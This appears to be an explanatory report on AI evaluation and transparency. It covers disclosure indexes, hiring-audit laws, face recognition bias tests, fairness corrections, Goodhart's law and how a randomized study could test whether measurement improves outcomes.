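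Developers tend to publish more detailed reports after release than at launch, but fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did. A hospital that had already built its service around GPT-3.5 would have learned about any problem too late to choose another model.

The study measured how much detail developers gave about their evaluations, not how good those evaluations were. A developer that fully documented its results on BBQ could score 3 for bias, despite that test's weaknesses. A low score doesn't prove that a developer failed to test, since it may have kept the results private. The study also left out products built for a particular use, such as the hospital's chatbot, and it can't show what developers have published about models released in 2026.

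### Transparency scores and self-reports

Each year, Stanford researchers publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main model, including its training data, risks and economic impact. The average for 13 companies was about 41 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups of companies, scoring near 75, 35 and 15.

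The fall from 58 to 41 may overstate the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the questions in 2025 for the first time. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but only a comparison on the same questions would show how much of that fall came from Meta disclosing less.

Some of the difference between companies' scores may also reflect how much time went into preparing their reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Companies that wrote their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve them scored considerably higher.

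A company can release a model's weights, so that others can run it, without disclosing much about how it made the model. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A hospital that downloaded a model from one of the three lower-scoring companies could test it as often as it liked and still know little about its training data.

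Companies can also describe their practices under the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. They answer a standard questionnaire, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers without auditing them. The answers can therefore show only which practices a company is willing to claim in public. Surveys of companies also record only what respondents claim. If asked whether it tests its AI for bias, one hospital might answer yes because it had compared results for 5,000 patients, and another because it had read the vendor's brochure.

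Distinguishing between these kinds of evidence helps a buyer. Outsiders have checked that the disclosures in the Stanford index are public, but not that they are true. A third-party evaluation tests the model itself, though usually only through the questions an outsider can send it. If nobody outside the company has tested a vendor's claim, the hospital should give it less weight, however detailed it is.

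### Why companies measure some things and not others

One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives some support to the product adoption motive, because it found that companies selling to other businesses are considerably more transparent. On questions about how they make their models, four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. Business customers probably ask harder questions than the public does, although four companies are too few to rule out other explanations. A hospital could press for disclosure by making it a condition of purchase, especially if several hospitals ask for the same thing.

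Concern for reputation gives companies good reason to test for abusive output and little reason to report unequal performance. An abusive reply from a chatbot can make the news within hours, and an academic interviewee said that companies focus on toxic output because it fits their existing idea of corporate risk. A 7-point gap in the quality of advice for patients with limited English is much less likely to make the news unless the company publishes it.

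Lawsuits can force companies to measure. Liu reports that SafeRent, which scores rental applicants, settled a case in 2024 on terms that require a third party to validate any new screening score before use. Under a 2022 settlement with the US government, Meta had to report its results against numerical targets to an independent reviewer every four months. But the fear of a lawsuit can also stop a company from measuring, because a written record of a gap may help people who sue. Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect developers who report problems in good faith. Such a rule should protect reporting without excusing the harm, or a company could publish a discriminatory result and continue as before.

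Evaluation also takes money and staff time. Interviewees described a lack of research staff and ready-made methods, and one called designing new methods "incredibly time consuming". This is a fair explanation for thin reporting on privacy or labour, but it is less convincing for energy, because a developer that rents or runs thousands of computers normally knows how long it used them. Some of the other figures needed may be hard to get, though. One interviewee said some computing providers won't disclose even a data centre's postcode, which a developer needs to estimate emissions.

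### Laws, examiners and promises

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring an impact assessment when an organisation deployed certain AI systems, every year afterwards, and within 90 days of a substantial change. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Liu notes that the new law drops the duties to assess impacts and manage risks. It focuses instead on telling people about the use of AI, explaining decisions that go against them and having a human review those decisions.

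These rights may help a rejected job applicant more than an assessment that nobody reads. But one person's explanation doesn't reveal a pattern across applicants. In the hiring example, every qualified applicant from group B whom the tool rejected could get a reason and a review, and still not know that the tool shortlisted group A far more often. Someone has to compare the results for both groups to find that out, and Colorado's new law no longer requires this comparison as part of an impact assessment.

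US banks face more scrutiny than most users of AI, but OCC guidance from 2026 on managing model risk leaves out generative AI and agents. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and covers the validation of vendors' products. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, welcomes the end of rules that didn't fit language models but warns against putting nothing in their place.

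The OCC partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its bank examiners, which is most relevant to generative AI and agents. It covers testing, monitoring, vendors and internal audit, and calls for stronger controls where a failure could do more damage, so a simple program that can start payments may need more checking than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards, so banks don't have to meet it, though they may still treat it as a requirement. The American Banker piece notes that a congressional watchdog found an earlier set of bank guidance to be effectively a rule.

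On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the agreement carries out a non-binding accord.

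In Cen and Alur's terms, these will be external rather than third-party auditors, because the companies will choose and pay them. Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but in the US a public board oversees those auditors. The announced controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The announcement does not mention fairness, energy use or jobs, so a company could keep every promise and still publish nothing about most of Reuel and colleagues' seven categories.

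### Whether measurement should stay voluntary

The best argument for keeping measurement voluntary is that many methods aren't ready. If a government had required every developer to report BBQ scores, companies would have spent money improving a score that may mostly reflect reasoning ability. Voluntary use lets researchers find such faults before the law requires a test. Reuel and colleagues, who favour mandatory disclosure, acknowledge that publicity about gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that new reporting duties could burden small developers and those in poorer countries most.

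Critics worry that companies will leave out unwelcome results. Suppose a vendor tests its chatbot in 12 languages, and it averages 84% in eight and 69% in the other four, or 79% overall. If the vendor publishes results for only the first eight, every figure in its report is true, so an outside auditor who checked only those figures would find nothing wrong. But a hospital with many patients who speak the other four languages would make a bad choice if it relied on the report.

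The record on environmental reporting supports the critics. Developers reported energy use in more detail in 2022 than in 2025. The changed incentives that interviewees described can explain this decline, but immature methods can't, because methods for measuring energy use did not get worse in between. On bias, both sides are partly right, since the tests are poor and companies also have reasons not to publish the results.

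It therefore seems sensible to treat the categories differently. Governments could require developers to disclose facts that only they hold and that don't depend on a contested test, such as electricity use, computing time, and the pay and conditions of data workers. For bias and unequal performance, governments could let developers choose their tests but require them to list the tests they ran and the categories they skipped. The hospital could ask for the same list without waiting for a law, by requiring each vendor that bids for its contract to name every language and patient group it tested and give a reason for each result it left out.

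## Whether measurement improves outcomes

A hospital that got such a list from every vendor would know more about the chatbot it was buying, but its patients would be no better off unless somebody acted on the information. For measurement to help anyone, four things have to happen in turn. In the hospital's case, they might look like this:

1. Someone measures the problem. Doctors find that the chatbot recommends the right level of care to 85% of fluent English speakers and 78% of patients with limited English.
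2. Someone with the power to act learns of it. The finding reaches the vendor, or the manager who decides which calls the chatbot handles.
3. The system or its use changes. The hospital sends callers with limited English to a nurse and an interpreter.
4. People fare better. Fewer of these callers stay at home with an emergency.

Any step in the chain can fail. The doctors' report may never reach the manager, or callers may wait so long for an interpreter that they hang up without getting any advice. Patients may also fare better for an unrelated reason, such as a new model that the vendor had already planned to release. Most studies of whether measurement works test one or two of these steps, and very few test the fourth.

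### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that publicity makes companies fix their products dates from 2018. Gender Shades was the first audit to compare commercial face analysis software by both gender and skin type. It tested products that classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, and it named the companies that made them: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the Chinese maker of Face++). The test photographs showed members of parliament from African and European countries.

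Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, report that all three companies released new versions within seven months. When the researchers repeated the test in August 2018, error for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company, and overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The researchers also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

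At least one named company's error fell by 30.4 points, so it must have started at 30.4% or more, about where Amazon's stood in August 2018. We can't tell from the study whether publicity made the difference, because it has no earlier result for Amazon or Kairos. If Amazon's error had been 55% at the time of the first audit, it would have fallen by 24 points without anyone naming the company, about as much as the named companies improved. If it had been 31% all along, the case for publicity would be much stronger. Testing Amazon in the first audit would have shown how much its error changed.

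The researchers also reused a test that the companies knew about. A company could have improved its score by training on similar pictures, mostly formal portraits in good light, without becoming much more accurate on teenagers or blurry photographs. A second test on new photographs would have shown how far the improvement extended.

Still, three companies made large improvements within months, mostly for the group the audit had highlighted, and general progress in the field probably doesn't explain all of that. The study is decent evidence that a public finding can lead companies to change their products. It doesn't cover the fourth step, because it counted errors on photographs and didn't track what happened to women the software misclassified.

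### What NIST's face recognition tests have shown since

NIST has tested face recognition, a related technology, for longer and on far more photographs. Face recognition compares faces to establish who someone is, so NIST's results don't continue the Gender Shades series, which tested software that classifies faces by gender. In face recognition, a false negative is a failure to link two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a link between photographs of two different people. In a police search, a false positive can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

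In 2019 NIST published a large study of how these errors differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a 2022 follow-up found that bias had decreased, but the size of the improvement was hard to measure.

A new algorithm can make fewer errors for every group while the ratio between the groups' error rates grows. Suppose an old algorithm wrongly matches 10 in 10,000 men and 100 in 10,000 women, and a new one wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 men and 50 in 10,000 women. Women now suffer half as many false matches, and the difference between the groups has fallen from 90 to 49 per 10,000. But the rate for women has gone from 10 times the rate for men to 50 times. A company advertising the smaller difference and a critic publishing the larger ratio would both be telling the truth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*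 therefore gives several figures for each algorithm, including the worst group's error rate, the best group's, and the ratio between them.

Some algorithms still have large gaps in false positive rates between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from searches of a database of about 350,000 people. In one, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In a third, the rates differed by a factor of three at most.

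These ratios partly reflect who is in the database, because someone with more lookalikes on file has more chances of a false match. The database holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches happened only within a group, these numbers alone would make the East Asian rate 3.4 times the Eastern European one. The remaining gap of roughly 60 times would come from how badly the algorithm tells East Asian women apart. West African women are the smallest of the three groups, so adjusting for the number of people on file raises their ratio from 19 to about 50. NIST warns that a police force with a different database would get different ratios.

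Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, in one update of NIST's tests, new algorithms for estimating a person's age from a photograph had smaller average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups than earlier ones.

None of this establishes that NIST's testing caused the improvement. Developers also gained better neural networks and more training photographs over the same years, and there is no comparable group of untested developers. But a force buying an algorithm can now use the test results to look for one with a small gap, whereas before 2019 it would mostly have had to rely on the vendor's claims.

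Whether people fare better is much less clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, that followed false matches in the United States by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin, one of those arrested, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Police had searched with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested him without corroborating evidence.

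NIST's demographic searches used good, visa-style photographs, so an algorithm's better score on them would probably have done little for Gatlin. A rule against arresting anyone solely because of a match might have helped him. The Federation of American Scientists considers rules on how the software is used easier to introduce soon than unbiased algorithms. It also warns that a human check is not enough, because the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on the hardest cases.

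Nine is a minimum, since many wrongful arrests never become public. Without a count of the searches police run each year, nobody can tell whether the rate of such arrests per search is rising or falling.

### New York's audit law

Face recognition developers choose to send their algorithms to NIST, but New York City has made audits of some hiring tools mandatory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year, to publish a summary, and to tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid tools with low ratios. Publicity is supposed to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and make employers and vendors want better results.

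*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 of these employers had posted both.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law by posting no audit. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not apply to them. It often doesn't, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If two employers buy identical software, and one gives its score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, while the other does the reverse, only the first needs an audit. Outsiders cannot check those weights. Of the 26 employers that answered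 the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

A missing audit could have other explanations. The employer may not have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have put the audit on a page that nobody could find. It may also have paid for an audit and kept it private. Several auditors said in interviews that they had clients who did this. Employers have an incentive to do so, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

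For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, 116 in all. Of these, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* counted individual ratios instead of audits, and found only nine out of 386 below 0.8. Both findings can be right because the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they fall at random, about half of reports with 30 ratios will have at least one low ratio.

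Many of the ratios mean little anyway. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. One audit used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores, so its results contained no information about the tool.

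The audits also cannot show whether hiring tools became fairer after the law took effect. Of 25 audit reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the new reports reused data from the same period, and the reports seldom made clear whether the tool had changed. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have improved the tool, or the auditor might have used a different set of applicants. Some employers also posted the new report at the old one's web address, so the earlier figures disappeared.

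The city did little to detect violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the law's first two years by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city agency in charge had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company may account for several of them. Of the test calls they made to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency.

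Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the agency received very few real complaints. This is unsurprising, because rejected applicants can't see how the tool treated other applicants.

*Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. That seems right, but it doesn't show that compulsory measurement fails in general, because employers decided for themselves whether to measure and hardly anyone checked. The law also placed its duties on employers, most of whom rent their tools from vendors and can't change the underlying model. When an audit found a problem, their main options were to use the tool differently or stop using it. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Its applicants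 may be better off, or they may now face human reviewers whose bias nobody audits.

Enforcement may soon improve. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Connecticut has chosen a lighter approach. Cunningham and Witt explain that from October 2027, employers there must tell applicants about automated tools but need not audit them. Courts may, however, consider an employer's own bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test.

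### Corrections that moved the errors

An organisation that finds a fairness gap and changes its system can still leave people worse off. The Ontario college study by McConvey and colleagues is good evidence of this because the researchers knew which students had completed their programmes. They tested six fairness corrections to a system that predicts who will drop out, using the records of 42,138 students that they had not used to train it. Three of the corrections went wrong in different ways.

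| Correction and group | Struggling students missed, before and after | Successful students flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score": women | 56% → 84% | 3% → 0.2% |
| The same: men | 41% → 73% | 7% → 0.5% |
| Replacing predictions that seem biased: international students | 56% → 77% | 2% → 1% |
| The same: domestic students | 44% → 44% | 8% → 8% |
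| Separate cut-offs to equalise flag rates: international students | 56% → 9% | 2% → 50% |
| The same: domestic students | 44% → 16% | 8% → 37% |

With the bias scores, the gap between women and men in the share of struggling students missed shrank from 15.5 percentage points to 10.3. It shrank because the system had almost stopped flagging anyone, so advisers would have missed many more struggling students of both sexes.

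The second correction treated international students as disadvantaged because there were fewer of them, although the system already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. After the correction, the system predicted success for even more international students, including many who were about to fail. Another of the six corrections had the same fault. When the researchers changed it to help the group with the worse predictions, the gap narrowed, though some students still gained at others' expense.

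With separate cut-offs, the system missed the fewest students but flagged more than half of all students. The researchers estimate that advisers can contact between 8% and 25% of students, so most of those flagged would not have been contacted.

The researchers did all of this on a copy of the system that they built from the college's records, because they could not experiment on the vendor's live product. The exact percentages therefore probably don't apply elsewhere. Some trade-off was unavoidable because the groups completed their programmes at different rates. More generally, changing what a model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, can achieve more than adjusting its scores, but here only the vendor could make that change.

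Flagging students more accurately improves outcomes only if the advisers' help works, and McConvey and colleagues note that there is little evidence that help prompted by such systems reduces dropout.

### Companies that measured, acted and measured again

Few companies have published a gap, tried to close it and then published a second measurement. Airbnb, the home rental platform, is one of them. It tracks how often US guests who try to reserve a listing end up with a confirmed booking, and compares the rates by guests' perceived race. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares two years:

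| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Successful bookings, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Failed bookings, Black rate divided by white rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Between the two measurements, Airbnb let more guests use Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without the host's approval. Some hosts had offered it only to guests whose past reviews were all positive, which excluded people with slightly imperfect records. Airbnb also made pending requests more prominent on hosts' screens, so that fewer went unanswered.

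Measurement was useful here partly because it showed that an earlier remedy had fallen short. Airbnb had stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they accepted the booking. Airbnb acknowledged that this reduced the gap only slightly, and its civil rights adviser told The Spokesman-Review that the effect was smaller than expected. Without measuring the effect, a company would probably have assumed that hiding the photographs had solved the problem.

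The headline figure nonetheless somewhat overstates how far Black guests caught up. Failed bookings fell from 8.6% to 5.2% for Black guests and from 5.9% to 3.8% for white guests, which narrowed the gap from 2.7 points to 1.4. If the Black guests' rate had fallen only in proportion to the white guests' rate, the gap would still have narrowed to about 1.7 points. So roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from bookings succeeding more often for everyone, and the rest from Black guests catching up. Black guests benefited either way, but Airbnb might have made the general improvement without measuring race, because any rental company wants its hosts to answer requests.

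Airbnb attributes the improvement to several factors and has no comparison group. Travel also changed a lot between 2021 and 2023 as the pandemic eased. Airbnb could have learned much more by first introducing the new rules for a random half of its listings. Its case still covers all four steps better than most, because a confirmed booking is something guests want, not just a property of the software.

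Other before-and-after cases have a similar gap in their evidence. Epic released a more accurate sepsis model the year after University of Michigan researchers published their critical test of the first one, but nobody has shown that the test prompted the new version or that the new version saved any patients. Liu's study of property tax in Cook County gives stronger evidence on whether the change worked, because Liu compared Chicago with regions that got the new model later. But the study doesn't show whether the county would have replaced its old method without years of published evidence that owners of cheap homes were paying too much.

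### Goodhart's law

A measure that works well can stop working once people are judged by it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Null Compliance* uses this idea to explain why measurements close to a threshold, such as the 0.8 in the four-fifths rule, deserve particular suspicion.

New York's audits offer an opening for it. Where a hiring tool gives applicants a score, the city counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer really uses. Take an employer with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, which interviews the 200 people with the highest scores:

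| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median, original tool | 600 | 400 | 0.67 |
| Above the median, adjusted tool | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| Among the top 200, either tool | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |

The vendor raises the audit figure from 0.67 to 0.92 by reweighting a few questions that mostly affect middling applicants. Eighty people from group B move from just below the median to just above it. The audit result now looks excellent, but the employer interviews the same 200 people as before. Nobody has lied or broken the audit rules. The share of each group above the median was a rough but fair guide to the tool's behaviour until the vendor had a reason to change that share.

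There is no public evidence that a vendor has done this. But the college's bias scores unintentionally had a similar effect. The correction reduced the gap it targeted, but advisers would have missed more students. If an organisation rewards staff for a smaller gap, some of them will probably find the easiest way to reduce it.

Auditors in New York could close this loophole by using the employer's real cut-off. More generally, it helps to keep at least one measure that nobody's pay or contract depends on. A hospital might pay its vendor according to the chatbot's score on doctors' questions, but also count how many callers later arrive with an emergency that the chatbot missed. If the score improves but the number of missed emergencies doesn't fall, the vendor has probably been tuning the chatbot to the test.

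Measurement can be useful despite Goodhart's law, which sceptics sometimes treat as a reason not to measure at all. In the example, the original 0.67 was informative, and without it the employer would have known nothing. The distortion is worst when a lot depends on the number and the number is much easier to change than the thing it stands for. It is a smaller worry for an internal test that a team runs to find its own mistakes.

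### No controlled study of the frameworks

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether adopting the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI systems work better or treat people more fairly, or whether it prevents harm. The evidence above, on individual audits, a local law and particular corrections, applies to the frameworks only indirectly, because each framework combines many such activities and lets organisations choose among them.

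Comparing adopters with other organisations would not show whether adoption improves outcomes. A company that seeks an ISO certificate probably already has a compliance department, a cautious board and demanding customers, so its systems might have been safer than average without the certificate. It is also hard to tell which organisations have adopted the AI RMF, since an organisation can claim to follow it after doing little to apply it.

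Incident counts can mislead about whether measurement improves outcomes, because better measurement finds more problems. Suppose two hospitals' chatbots each give 100 dangerous answers a year. One hospital adopts a framework that halves the number to 50, and its new monitoring catches 60% of them, so it records 30 incidents. The other changes nothing, catches 20% of its 100, and records 20. A regulator who compared the two records would conclude that the framework had made things worse.

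Trends over time are also weak evidence about whether measurement improves outcomes. Developers' reports on bias and energy use became less detailed after NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023, but the political climate and commercial pressures also changed, and the reports might have been even less detailed without the framework.

Supporters of the frameworks can fairly reply that management standards usually lack trials, and that nobody should wait for one before testing a triage tool. This is a good argument for the parts that are specific and take little effort, such as writing down what the organisation did not measure. It is weaker for a long programme of documentation that takes nurses or engineers away from other work, because the organisation would lose that work for an unknown benefit.

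### How to isolate the effect of measurement

A good study would need organisations that adopt a framework at different times, for reasons unrelated to how safe they already are. The simplest way to arrange this is to choose the order at random. Someone outside those organisations would also need to measure the results.

In a hypothetical study, 60 hospitals with similar chatbots agree to adopt the AI RMF's Measure function within two years. A computer sorts the hospitals into three groups of 20. Throughout the study, an outside team of doctors grades a random sample of every hospital's chatbot conversations in the same way and keeps the grades secret until the study ends.

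| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 hospitals | Not yet | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Next 20 hospitals | Not yet | Not yet | Adopted | Adopted |
| Last 20 hospitals | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Adopted |

Hospitals are easier to recruit because all of them eventually adopt the framework. Secret grading solves the problem with incident counts, because the outside doctors check every hospital equally closely. It also limits the damage from Goodhart's law, since hospitals can't tailor their work to a test they never see.

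Suppose the chatbots give wrong advice in 15% of conversations everywhere in the first six months. In the next six months, the rate falls to 10% at the 20 hospitals that have adopted the framework and to 13% at the other 40. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of adoption is then a reduction of 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points.

The precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of hospitals. If the change in error rates varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points, then

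standard error = 4 × √(1/20 + 1/40) = 1.1 points

and the 95% margin is about 2.1 points. The framework would probably have reduced errors by somewhere between 0.9 and 5.1 points. With six hospitals instead of 60, the margin would be nearly 7 points, and grading more conversations at each would barely reduce it.

The study should also record what happened at each of the four steps. If adoption has no effect, the hospitals will want to know whether staff failed to find the problems, found them and told nobody, or made changes that didn't work, because each failure calls for a different remedy. Having half the hospitals publish their results could test whether publicity adds anything, though the study would need many more hospitals to detect a difference between the two halves.

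This design has two practical problems. If all 60 hospitals buy from one vendor, and the first group's complaints lead the vendor to fix its chatbot, the fix will reach every hospital and the study will show no difference between groups. The organisers could assign vendors rather than hospitals to groups, if there are enough vendors. And if the outside doctors discover that a chatbot is telling people with chest pain to stay at home, they will have to warn the hospital at once, whichever group it is in. They should agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency, so that they don't share all their findings.

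New York City could run something similar at little extra cost. Its agency can't inspect thousands of employers at once, so it could choose the order at random. Researchers could then send matched applications to employers already inspected and to others still waiting, to learn whether inspections change who gets an interview. Neither the published audits nor the comptroller's review can show this. Researchers could also study whether Connecticut's notice law changes hiring, but they will need to collect their first results before October 2027.
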